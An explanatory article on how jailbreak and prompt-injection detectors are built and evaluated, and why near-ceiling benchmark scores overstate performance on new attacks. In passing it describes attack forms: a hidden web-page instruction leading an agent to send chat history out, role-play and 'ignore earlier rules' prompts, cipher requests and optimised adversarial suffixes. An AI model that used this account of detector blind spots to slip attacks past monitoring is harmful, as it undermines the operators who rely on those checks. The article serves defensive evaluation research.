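# Why jailbreak detectors score better on benchmarks than on new attacks, and what leave-one-attack-out evaluation shows

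## Jailbreak detectors and how they are scored

A jailbreak detector scores how likely a prompt is to be an attack on a large language model or a request for harmful help. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but some wordings get past this training, so a company that runs a chatbot may add a detector and block or review prompts that score too high. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled prompts, and many detectors score almost perfectly on them. The same detectors can do much worse on attacks, or on harmless text, from sources outside their training data. How informative a benchmark score is depends on what the benchmark's makers counted as an attack, where they got the prompts and which error they measured.

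### Jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give harmful output that its developers trained it to refuse. A plain harmful request asks for the same output without any trick. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. It starts from 264 plain requests, called seed prompts, and applies known techniques such as role-play to turn them into attack prompts that seek the same harmful output. Across eight models with public weights, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% on the attack prompts.

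*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) splits a typical jailbreak into a payload, which is the harmful request, and a template, which is the reusable setting that seems to justify it. A detector that responds only to familiar templates will miss new ones. One that responds only to payloads will treat a jailbreak and a plain harmful request alike, which may or may not be what its owner wants. The models under attack may also respond to the template. Three of the larger models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, and one possible explanation is that they refuse whatever looks like a jailbreak, regardless of the payload.

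Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term, complained that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking. By his test, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's open-source security tools, gives the example of a travel-planning agent that opens a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside address. Summarising a chat and opening a web address are ordinary tasks, but here the instruction came from the wrong party. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) accordingly describes the problem as "instruction-boundary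 confusion" rather than merely harmful text.

The security organisation OWASP instead classes jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, in a passage quoted in FireTail's *Prompt Injection* (2025). OWASP also acknowledges in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* that people often use the terms interchangeably.

Benchmarks often group different kinds of prompt under one label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) labels four kinds "malicious": harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, and attempts to extract hidden information such as a password. A detector's score under that label depends heavily on the mixture. In Fomin's tests, LlamaGuard, a Meta classifier for unsafe conversation, flagged 97.4% of the plain harmful requests and 28.9% of the jailbreaks. ProtectAI's detector, which was trained on prompt injections, flagged none of the harmful requests and 73.6% of the jailbreaks. These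 results don't show which detector is better, because a benchmark with mostly plain requests would favour LlamaGuard and one with mostly jailbreaks would favour ProtectAI's detector.

### Three kinds of detector

A fine-tuned text classifier is a small language model further trained on labelled prompts to output the probability that a text is an attack. Meta's PromptGuard 2, a typical example, comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that the smaller version takes about 19 milliseconds to classify a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a data-centre chip. Because such a classifier needs only the text, it can protect any model, including one whose internals are inaccessible.

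The second option is to use a general language model as a judge. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of detectors for cyber-attack requests, adds the user's text to a fixed instruction, sends both to a Gemini model and takes the verdict from its answer. A judge needs no training of its own, but it is expensive to run. One that is about as capable as the model it guards can double the cost of every exchange.

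An activation probe avoids most of that cost by reusing work that the guarded model does anyway. Fomin's version goes as follows.

1. Run the prompt through the language model. At each of its layers the model computes an activation, a long vector of numbers, for every token.
2. Take the activation *h* at one layer and one token. Fomin uses the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model, at the last token of the user's message, where *h* has 4,096 entries.
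3. Compute *w·h + b*: multiply each entry of *h* by a weight from the vector *w*, add up the products, and add the constant *b*.
4. Compare the result with a threshold, and flag the prompt if it is higher.

Suppose *h* has three entries instead of 4,096, with *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), *w* = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and *b* = −0.5. Then *w·h* = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, and the score *z* = *w·h + b* is 0.6. The logistic function 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) converts this score to a probability of about 0.65. Since the function always rises with *z*, a threshold of 0.5 on the probability is equivalent to a threshold of 0 on the score.

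The standard way to train the probe is logistic regression, which finds the *w* and *b* that bring the probability as close as possible to 1 on the malicious training prompts and to 0 on the benign ones. Training doesn't change the language model itself. Probes differ in which activations they use. The simplest one in Kramár and colleagues' study averages *w·x* over the activations *x* of all tokens in the prompt. They estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model judge. Whoever runs a probe needs access to the model's activations.

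### Error rates and AUROC on eight prompts

Suppose that a detector gives these scores to four attacks and four benign prompts. The scores are invented.

| Prompt | True label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play template around a request for malware | attack | 0.95 |
| Order to ignore all earlier rules, then a harmful request | attack | 0.80 |
| Shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods | benign | 0.70 |
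| Harmful request inside a short story | attack | 0.60 |
| Installation notes for a program | benign | 0.40 |
| Harmful request in a cipher | attack | 0.30 |
| Request to summarise an e-mail | benign | 0.20 |
| Question about baking bread | benign | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the top four prompts. These include three of the four attacks, so the true-positive rate, the share of attacks flagged, is 75%. They also include the shopkeeper's question, one of the four benign prompts, so the false-positive rate, the share of benign prompts flagged, is 25%. Some studies instead report the false-negative rate, the share of attacks missed, which here is also 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but catches only half of the attacks. Lowering it to 0.25 catches every attack but flags half of the benign prompts.

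The high score for the shopkeeper's question is a realistic mistake. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) notes that detectors often flag "pseudo-malicious prompts", harmless queries whose wording makes them look harmful, and gives a question much like the shopkeeper's as an example.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random benign prompt, with 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect ranking. Four attacks and four benign prompts make 16 pairs. The attacks scored 0.95 and 0.80 each outscore all four benign prompts, the one scored 0.60 outscores three, and the one scored 0.30 outscores two. The detector therefore ranks 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 13/16, or about 0.81. The name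 comes from an equivalent calculation, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold and measures the area under the curve.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all eight scores leaves it at 13/16 but lowers the highest score to 0.475, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing.

Anyone who deploys a detector therefore has to choose an operating point, the threshold at which it runs, usually based on the false-positive rate they can tolerate. That rate has to be low because most prompts are harmless. At 1%, a service that receives a million benign prompts a day flags 10,000 of them. For this reason, Chennabasappa and colleagues report both AUROC and the share of attacks that a detector catches when it flags 1% of benign prompts. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) sets the threshold at the 0.99 quantile of a detector's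 scores on benign prompts, the value that 99% of those scores do not exceed. The study uses 399 benign prompts, so the threshold depends on the about four that score highest, and a few odd prompts could move it considerably.

A judge model that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so the wording of its instruction sets the balance between attacks caught and false alarms. Fomin tested four wordings with the same Llama model on prompt injections hidden in outside content. With the wording most cautious about flagging attacks, the model caught 11% of them and falsely flagged 1.4% of benign prompts. With another, which told it to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% and falsely flagged 18.9%.

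### Where the test prompts come from

Researchers usually assemble a detection benchmark by pooling public datasets, most of which someone else collected for another purpose. Fomin's pool has 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Seven of the datasets give an idea of the range:

| Dataset | Contents | Prompts | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | plain harmful requests | 520 | 100% |
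| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 10,114 | 100% |
| BIPIA | instructions planted in e-mails, code and tables | 15,000 | 95.3% |
| WildJailbreak | role-play and similar jailbreaks | 2,210 | 90.5% |
| SafeGuard | mixed attacks and benign prompts | 8,236 | 30.3% |
| Enron | company e-mails | 10,000 | 0% |
| Dolly 15k | everyday instructions | 10,000 | 0% |

Fomin merges two of the datasets, which leaves 17. Six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, and together these supply 61% of the prompts. Of the six mixed datasets, BIPIA and WildJailbreak are more than 90% malicious. Only the other four, which hold 23% of the prompts, contain attacks and benign text from the same source in roughly comparable numbers. For most of the prompts, therefore, any feature that identifies the source also indicates the label.

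The researcher then divides the pool into training and test prompts. The simplest way is a random split, such as training on a random 80% and testing on the remaining 20%. In *k*-fold cross-validation, the researcher shuffles the pool, cuts it into *k* equal parts and runs *k* rounds, called folds, each time testing on a different part and training on the rest. Every prompt is used for testing exactly once, and the final score combines the rounds. Fomin uses five folds, each with roughly 84,000 training prompts and 21,000 test prompts.

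Cross-validation makes better use of the data than a single split, and its result depends less on how the data happens to be shuffled. But both methods estimate how well the detector will do on further prompts from the same sources in the same proportions, because shuffling spreads each source across the training and test data. Of the 10,000 Enron e-mails, about 8,000 land in the training data of any given fold and about 2,000 in its test data, so the detector is always tested on Enron e-mails after training on others. Official test sets have the same problem when they come from the same collection as the training set, as they do for all six datasets in Fomin's pool that have an official test set.

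Test prompts from the same sources as the training data are in-distribution. Prompts from a source or process absent from the training data are out-of-distribution, and a researcher can imitate that case by holding out a whole dataset or a whole attack family (a set of jailbreaks made by the same method). Cross-validation is a sound way to predict a detector's performance when future traffic resembles the pool. Future traffic differs from the pool because attackers invent new methods, partly to get past detectors, and because no company's ordinary traffic is a fixed mix of Enron e-mails and everyday instructions.

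### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a detector and the data it later classifies. A shift can alter three separate things, which are easier to describe if we write *x* for a prompt and *y* for its label.

When new attacks appear, the distribution of *x* among attacks changes. Kramár and colleagues test for this change with existing jailbreaks and attacks from automated red teaming (a program that searches for prompts that get past the detector). Neither kind appears in the data they use to train the probes and set the thresholds. With the threshold fixed, this change can affect the true-positive rate but not the false-positive rate, because the benign prompts stay the same.

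New benign traffic changes the distribution of *x* among harmless prompts, so false alarms may multiply while detection of attacks stays the same. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) describes two prompt-injection detectors that flagged every passage they were given from harmless README files, the documents that explain a software project to its users. This is an extreme case, and the study excludes both detectors as unusable. One of them also flagged two of five plain sentences such as "The weather is nice today", so its false alarms extended well beyond README files.

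Datasets can also differ in what they count as malicious, which changes the probability of *y* for the same *x*. BIPIA labels some planted instructions as attacks even though they only ask for a book recommendation or a summary of a report. Biswas leaves these out of the test because a detector is arguably right to give them a low score, and keeps categories such as scams and instructions to answer in a cipher. A detector that ignores the request for a book recommendation is therefore wrong by BIPIA's labels but reasonable by Biswas's. Moving the threshold cannot satisfy both, since the same input would need two different answers. Before attributing a drop in score between two datasets to a failure to recognise new attacks, one has to check that both define an attack the same way.

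## What a near-ceiling benchmark score shows

A benchmark is saturated when its scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates better detectors from worse ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires that the best systems be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores be close to the benchmark's ceiling, which is estimated from the scores achieved so far. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark is stagnated rather than saturated. For example, if five detectors all catch about 70% of attacks, they may share a weakness that a new method will remove, or the test set may be too small to rank them.

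Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks for language models, and 29 scored high or very high on their saturation index. The index measures only how tightly the top five scores cluster, so scores on some of the 29 may have stopped improving below the maximum.

### Solved tasks, leaked tests and attacks that no longer work

Akhtar and colleagues accept that near-ceiling scores can reflect real mastery, but only if the benchmark is a valid measure of the task. For jailbreak detection, the test prompts would have to represent both the attacks and the harmless traffic that a detector will receive. A near-ceiling score is weak evidence of mastery on a pool like Fomin's, where most prompts come from datasets that are entirely malicious or entirely benign.

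Leaked test data can cause saturation, because a detector trained on the test prompts may have memorised their labels. But benchmarks also saturate without a leak. Akhtar and colleagues found the four private benchmarks in their sample about as saturated as the 56 public ones, although four is a small sample. Test prompts that closely resemble the training prompts can have much the same effect on a detector's score as a leak, even if no prompt appears in both sets.

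A collection of attacks can also saturate as a test of the attacked models, when those models stop giving harmful answers to it. AIMS's *JailbreakBench*, an entry in a Stanford database of benchmarks, lists the widely used collection of the same name as "saturated". The entry covers how attacked models respond to five jailbreak methods. It doesn't measure detectors, which could still miss those attacks or flag harmless prompts.

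### How easily detectors reach the ceiling

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) used 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts. Over 30 random splits into training and test sets, a fine-tuned version of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, had a mean AUROC of 0.997. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.987. All but 78 of the jailbreaks came from one collection, by Shen and colleagues. Hawkins and colleagues also made extra versions of the prompts by translating them into Spanish and back and then swapping in synonyms. Unless all versions of a prompt are in the same set, some test prompts are near-copies of training prompts.

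Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, came even closer to the ceiling without training a classifier at all. Their detector measures how a language model's uncertainty changes as it reads a prompt:

1. Run the prompt through the model and take the activation for each token at one layer, about 69% of the way through the network.
2. Convert each activation directly into a probability for every possible next token, skipping the remaining layers. Researchers call this shortcut the logit lens.
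3. Compute the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, for each token. Entropy is low when the model strongly expects a few particular tokens and high when it spreads its expectations widely.
4. Summarise the sequence of entropies in a single number, which serves as the score.

One such number, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction is down for the Llama and Qwen models tested and up for Gemma. If the entropies are 5.0, 4.2, 4.5, 3.9 and 3.1, three of the four steps go down, so the monotonicity for Llama is 0.75. Another, Kendall's tau, compares all pairs of tokens, not just neighbours. Nine of the ten pairs fall and one rises, which gives (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Nikolenko and colleagues used labelled prompts to find each model's direction, so the method still needs some.

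The table gives the AUROC of monotonicity for different pairings of public datasets. UltraChat contains ordinary chat prompts, and the benign half of JailbreakBench contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The harmful sets contain plain harmful requests, so the results mostly measure detection of those requests rather than of jailbreaks in the strict sense, despite the paper's subtitle.

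| Benign prompts | Harmful prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | AdvBench | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.803 |
| WildJailbreak | HarmBench | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.780 |
| WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | 0.936 | 0.981 | 0.801 |
| UltraChat | AdvBench | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |
| UltraChat | HarmBench | 0.956 | 0.928 | 0.725 |
| UltraChat | StrongREJECT | 0.790 | 0.797 | 0.704 |
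| JailbreakBench | mean of all three | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

Kendall's tau did worse on some pairings, with an AUROC of only 0.541 for Qwen on UltraChat and StrongREJECT.

The harmful prompts in the last row come from the same three datasets as those above it, so changing the benign prompts alone took the detector from near-perfect to worse than chance. For Llama, a random StrongREJECT request scored higher than a random JailbreakBench benign prompt only 9% of the time. AIMS lists JailbreakBench as saturated for models, yet a detector with an AUROC of 1.000 elsewhere fails on its benign prompts.

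Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score depends more on how a prompt is constructed than on whether it is harmful. They expect fewer errors in ordinary use, where most benign prompts are routine requests. That is reasonable, but the UltraChat rows are probably a better guide to such use, and their values range from 0.704 to 0.971. Prompt length affects entropy, so it may also explain part of the separation. Nikolenko and colleagues leave a comparison with detectors based on length or wording to future work.

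### What 200 test prompts can establish

Suppose a detector makes no mistakes on 200 test prompts. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)<sup>200</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. A perfect score on 200 prompts is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 1.5%. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.

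The bound is looser for each kind of error separately. If the 200 prompts are 100 attacks and 100 benign prompts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3% after a perfect score. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign prompts with no false positives. These calculations assume that the test prompts are a random sample of future traffic, so they don't limit the error rate on new kinds of prompts.

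Differences between detectors are just as hard to establish. On 200 prompts, scores of 99.0% and 99.5% differ by one correct answer. The usual standard error of a score *s* on *n* prompts is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which is 0.70 percentage points for the lower score and 0.50 for the higher. The standard error of the difference is √(0.70² + 0.50²), or 0.86 points. To meet the usual 95% criterion, the 0.5-point gap would have to exceed 1.96 times this, or about 1.7 points. With these scores, it would take roughly 2,300 prompts to tell the detectors apart. Akhtar and colleagues use a stricter version of this test, replacing *n* with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate their comparison. They also found that benchmarks with more test items tended to be less saturated.

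The formula treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples. When both detectors classify the same prompts, counting only the prompts on which one is right and the other wrong is more informative. If the detectors are equally good, each such prompt is like a coin toss. Five disagreements would all favour the same detector by chance about 6% of the time, and six about 3%. Meeting the 5% standard therefore takes at least six, which is a gap of 3 percentage points on 200 prompts. A test of this size can't show that a detector scoring 99.5% is better than one scoring 97%.

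AUROC can look more precise than it is because it compares every attack with every benign prompt. With 100 of each, there are 10,000 pairs, but they are not independent observations because they come from only 200 prompts. An AUROC of 0.999 means that ten pairs are in the wrong order, and all ten may involve the same attack.

### Wrong labels near the ceiling

Wrong labels matter more as scores rise. If 4 of 200 labels are wrong, a detector that classifies every prompt correctly scores 98%. A detector that matches the four wrong labels and classifies everything else correctly scores 100% and ranks higher. For a detector that scores 70%, four wrong labels are a minor concern because it makes many more real mistakes.

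A detector can learn to reproduce labelling mistakes if they follow a pattern that also appears in its training data. For example, a detector trained on part of BIPIA can learn to flag planted requests for book recommendations as attacks, and gain points for doing so when tested on the rest of the dataset. The last few points before the ceiling may then measure agreement with mistaken labels more than skill at detecting attacks.

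Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 40 had documented quality problems, such as wrong labels, leaked data or ambiguous questions. These benchmarks were more often saturated, but they were also older, so the study can't establish whether the flaws caused the saturation. Bad answer keys can also lower scores. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some tests in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions. Because the labels may be wrong, it is worth reading the prompts a detector supposedly gets wrong before trying to improve it from 99% to 100%.

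### Held-out prompts from the training collection

Researchers often call test prompts "held out" when they have only kept them out of training, so the prompts may still closely resemble the training data. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained small classifiers on compressed activations, using the public Jailbreak Classification dataset. They then built a held-out set of 100 jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection, which also supplied most of Hawkins and colleagues' jailbreaks. The jailbreaks in Jailbreak Classification come from the same collection as those in the held-out set.

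Kadali and Papalexakis give this relationship as a reason for their choice, calling the evaluations "consistent and distinct from the training corpus". The datasets are separate files, but their jailbreaks share a source, so the same prompt can appear in both unless someone removes the overlap. Removing exact duplicates would not be enough, because people copy popular jailbreaks and change a name or a few sentences. Kadali and Papalexakis also note that both datasets consist mainly of instructions such as role-play and orders to ignore safety rules, and that neither includes attacks made by automated optimisation.

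The 200 prompts tested a defence that skips layers of the model when the classifiers flag a prompt. The defence stopped 78 of the 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of the 100 benign prompts intact. The shared source makes the 78% harder to interpret as a forecast for new attacks, but it doesn't affect the paper's high classification scores, which come from Jailbreak Classification itself.

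### Choosing a probe layer on the reported folds

Choosing which layer a probe reads can inflate its score even if no test prompt enters its training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, study instructions to household robots that sound harmless but are dangerous to carry out, such as microwaving an egg. They trained a probe at every layer and used five-fold cross-validation to test each one on prompts outside its training folds. They then used the same test results both to choose the most accurate layer and to report its performance, and they acknowledge that their estimate is "not fully nested".

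The best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Suppose a model has 32 layers and a probe at any of them has a true accuracy of 99%. On 200 prompts, each probe has a 13% chance of making no mistakes. If the probes made their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one would score 100% would be about 99%. In practice, probes at different layers make many of the same mistakes, so the best score overstates accuracy by less, but it still overstates it on average.

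Nested cross-validation avoids the problem by choosing the layer separately for each held-out fold. The researcher sets aside one fold, compares layers using only the other four, trains the probe at the best layer, and tests it once on the held-out fold. The chosen layer may differ between folds, so the final score measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Nikolenko and colleagues' detector has a milder version of this problem, because they report the depth that worked best on average across their three models.

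Wang and colleagues' paper also shows how much the division into folds can affect the score. An earlier version reported an AUROC of 1.000 on 1,000 pairs of safe and dangerous instructions. The revised version uses a new set, built from combinations of household objects and places and balanced so that individual words don't predict the label. The probe's AUROC on this set was 0.905 with random folds, but 0.718 when all instructions about the same combination had to stay in the same fold. Much of the higher score had come from recognising combinations seen in training. Even 0.718 may be slightly high, because Wang and colleagues had already chosen the layer using random folds.

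### Separable samples

A near-ceiling score shows that the detector can separate the attacks from the benign prompts in the test set. This is useful because a detector that fails on familiar data is unlikely to work on new data. If the detector is a probe, a high score also shows that the model's activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups, but that information could be about topic, length or formatting rather than harm.

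*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests harm probes on two collections of harmless text. A probe that responded only to harm should have an AUROC close to 0.5 between them. A middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.792 between the two harmless collections and 0.933 between harmful and benign prompts from the same benchmark. An early-layer probe separated the harmless collections better (0.866) than it separated harmful from benign prompts (0.643). On a benchmark that took its attacks from one collection and its benign prompts from another, the early-layer probe could score well mostly by telling the collections apart.

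## How leave-one-out evaluation works

Leave-one-out evaluation simulates a new attack by treating a known one as unknown. In leave-one-attack-out evaluation, the researcher keeps one attack family out of training, tests the detector on that family, and repeats this for each family. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation does the same with whole datasets. Studies differ in what else they leave out, whether they retrain the detector, and how they combine the results.

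### The procedure

Suppose that the attacks belong to *K* families, *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>K</sub>. For each family *A*<sub>i</sub>, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Set aside *A*<sub>i</sub> and some benign test prompts, *B*<sub>i</sub>.
2. Choose the layer and any other settings using only the remaining attacks and benign prompts.
3. Train the detector on the remaining prompts, keeping back a few of them to set the threshold. Call the result *f*<sub>−i</sub>.
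4. Score *A*<sub>i</sub> and *B*<sub>i</sub> with *f*<sub>−i</sub>, and change nothing afterwards.

If *M* is the metric, such as AUROC, the score for one fold is

*s*<sub>i</sub> = *M*(*f*<sub>−i</sub>, *A*<sub>i</sub> ∪ *B*<sub>i</sub>),

and the usual summary is the mean, (*s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *s*<sub>K</sub>)/*K*. The generalisation gap is the in-distribution score minus this mean. In the leave-one-dataset-out version, a dataset *D*<sub>i</sub> takes the place of *A*<sub>i</sub> ∪ *B*<sub>i</sub>, so the test contains benign prompts only if the dataset does.

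*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026), for example, describes a collection of 1,012 harmful requests with adversarial suffixes, which are strings that a program finds by searching for text that stops a model from refusing. The collection has 312 attacks from a method called AdvPrompter, 200 each from GCG, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-HGA, and 100 from BEAST. In the BEAST fold, a probe would train on the other 912 attacks and then be tested on BEAST. In random five-fold cross-validation, every training set would include BEAST attacks.

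Step 2 requires nested cross-validation, with whole attack families as the inner folds. In the BEAST fold, the researcher compares layers by leaving out each of the other four families in turn. Randomly splitting the examples from those four families would favour layers that do well on familiar attacks.

### Origins in other fields

The procedure comes from domain generalisation, the study of how to train a model on data from several sources, or domains, so that it also works on a new one. For example, a researcher might train an image classifier on photographs and paintings, test it on sketches, and then repeat this with each of the other two types held out. Fomin cites *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) and WILDS (2021), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, as precedents. He claims only that applying the procedure to datasets of prompt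 attacks and measuring the resulting gap are new.

Intrusion detection, which looks for break-ins in network traffic or program behaviour, has the same problem, because a detector trained only on recorded attacks may miss new ones. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is close to that field. It studies AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and open files. Its detectors use an agent's messages and a log of the requests the agent's programs make to the operating system. They classify whole sessions rather than single prompts, but the paper's rules for holding out attacks would also suit jailbreak detectors.

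### Choosing the unit to leave out

An attack family is the natural unit for testing whether a detector can handle a new method, but an attack's name is not a reliable guide to its family. AutoDAN builds a suffix token by token, while AutoDAN-HGA recombines whole candidate prompts with a genetic algorithm, so the two use different methods despite their similar names.

An attack category, such as all jailbreaks or all instructions hidden in documents, is broader than a family and may contain several. A dataset is whatever its makers collected, which may be several families plus benign text. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower unit, an attack method applied to a particular victim model (the model under attack). Its detector reads the victim's activations, which differ between models even when the method is the same.

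Two awkward cases show how much holding out each unit removes from training: two attack families that start from the same list of harmful requests, and a single family whose prompts appear in three datasets.

| Unit left out | Two families share a request list | One family appears in three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Attack family | The requests stay in training through the other family | All copies leave, if every prompt has a family label |
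| Attack category | The requests leave if both families are in the category | All copies leave, if the category includes all three datasets |
| Dataset | The requests leave only if both families are in that dataset | Copies in the other two datasets stay |
| Method and victim | The requests stay in training through the other family | Copies aimed at other victims may stay |

Both cases occur in practice. Alshaalan and Rodrigues take the harmful requests for all five of their families from one earlier source by Zou and colleagues. In Fomin's pool, both WildJailbreak and another dataset, Qualifire, contain role-play attacks, so leaving out WildJailbreak doesn't make role-play new to the probe. Fomin notes that TaskTracker, an earlier activation probe, was trained without some types of attack, but its training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It could still benefit from wording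 or formatting peculiar to those datasets.

Fomin also left out whole categories. AdvBench and HarmBench are his two sets of plain harmful requests. The probe's accuracy on them was 71.1% when he left them out one at a time, but 44.6% when he left out both together. The two sets make up less than 1% of his prompts, so a general shortage of training data can't explain the drop. The probe had needed one set in its training data to recognise the other.

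For jailbreaks, the same change lowered accuracy only from 70.8% to 69.8%. But that category consisted of WildJailbreak and a multilingual dataset, and other datasets in the pool also contain jailbreaks. If those stayed in training, the probe still had plenty of jailbreaks to learn from. Removing related datasets doesn't always lower accuracy. On LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in e-mails, accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points when the other two datasets of hidden instructions were also removed from training.

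Qian and colleagues' unit is an attack method paired with a victim model, so leaving one out doesn't guarantee that the method is new to the detector. If a researcher pools attacks on several victims and leaves out GCG against Llama, GCG against Gemma can stay in the training data. This problem doesn't arise when all the attacks have the same victim, as in one of their experiments, where all 50 test configurations use Llama-2-7B-chat. Their task also differs from the usual one, because every prompt in their test streams is an attack and the detector has to decide whether recent prompts come from a known source or a new one. A false alarm here is a known attack mistaken for a new one, so the results don't measure how often the detector would flag harmless prompts.

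### Keeping related material out of training

Researchers need to separate the harmful requests used for training and testing, as well as the attack families. A probe trained on a request for malware with a GCG suffix may recognise the same request with a BEAST suffix, and the researcher would wrongly credit it with recognising a new attack. With AdvBench's 520 requests, a researcher could build the training attacks from 400 and the left-out family's test attacks from the other 120. No test attack would then share a method or a request with the training data, but the test would be smaller.

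Training must also exclude close relatives of the left-out attack. Fomin merges Gandalf, a set of 114 attempts to extract a password, into the much larger Mosscap because both use the same instruction telling the model to guard the password. Otherwise, the probe would have trained on about 10,000 prompts with that instruction before its test on Gandalf. King and colleagues sort their attacks into 12 mechanisms and group these into seven folds. One fold combines three ways of stealing credentials: reading them directly, copying them into a log, and redirecting network traffic. A detector tested on any of the three has therefore trained on none of them. The worked examples in the instructions for their judge models also come only from the other folds.

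Even when a whole dataset is left out, exact copies of its prompts can remain in the training data. Fomin found that 10.5% of his prompts had exact duplicates in other datasets, and all the duplicated prompts were benign. If a prompt appears in both Dolly and OpenOrca, leaving out Dolly keeps the OpenOrca copy in training. Fomin argues that leave-one-dataset-out evaluation eliminates this leak, but it does so only if the researcher first removes duplicates across datasets.

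Benign test prompts must be absent from training and preferably come from a new source. When King and colleagues leave out an attack, they also leave out benign sessions from the same host, such as a third-party tool server they tampered with to create the attack. If those sessions stayed in training, a detector could learn to treat the host itself as a sign of safety and miss the attack. But leaving out attacks and benign text together makes a drop in score harder to explain, since the detector may be missing the new attacks or flagging the new benign text. Testing the new attacks once with familiar kinds of benign text and once with unfamiliar kinds would separate these two causes.

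The threshold must not depend on the left-out attack. Qian and colleagues set theirs using only known sources and freeze it before testing on the new source. In their main comparison, they allow alarms on at most 1% of streams from a single known source and 5% of streams that switch between two. Fomin's main results use a threshold of 0.5 fixed in advance, so it doesn't depend on the left-out attack either. He also reports that a threshold of 0.01 would have raised the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.793 to 0.848. He found that threshold by searching the held-out predictions, so 0.848 is an optimistic figure.

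The same goes for the layer and every other setting. In his comparison of four language models, Fomin chose each model's layer by its accuracy on the left-out datasets. On Llama, that accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the seven combinations of layer and token he tried, so the choice can matter a good deal. Any resulting bias raises the held-out scores and makes the generalisation gap look smaller, which works against his argument.

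In Alshaalan and Rodrigues's study, the choice of settings affects which detector wins. Their detector tracks a model's uncertainty about each next token and raises an alarm when the uncertainty stays high for long enough. The baseline looks for the least predictable stretch of text in a prompt, using whichever of five stretch lengths did best on the left-out attack family. When they left out each of the five families in turn, their detector led the baseline by 0.51 to 0.48 with the sensitivity setting that had given the highest F1 on the full benchmark, which includes every family. With the standard setting, it trailed by 0.47 to 0.48. In the first comparison, both detectors' settings were chosen using information about the left-out attacks, and the lead is too small to trust.

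### Retraining the detector or only resetting its threshold

Fomin trains a new probe for each left-out dataset, which takes minutes per fold with logistic regression. He warns that this could be impractical for detectors that need compute-intensive fine-tuning. King and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models for each of seven folds and each of three kinds of evidence, so the held-out test alone took 63 training runs.

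Alshaalan and Rodrigues's detector has no trained parts, so in their leave-one-attack-out test only the threshold changes from fold to fold. This makes the test weaker, because each prompt gets the same score in every fold, and the AUROC for BEAST is the same whether or not BEAST attacks were used to set the threshold. Consistent with this, the detector's AUROC, averaged over six language models, was 0.89 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.90 in the leave-one-attack-out test.

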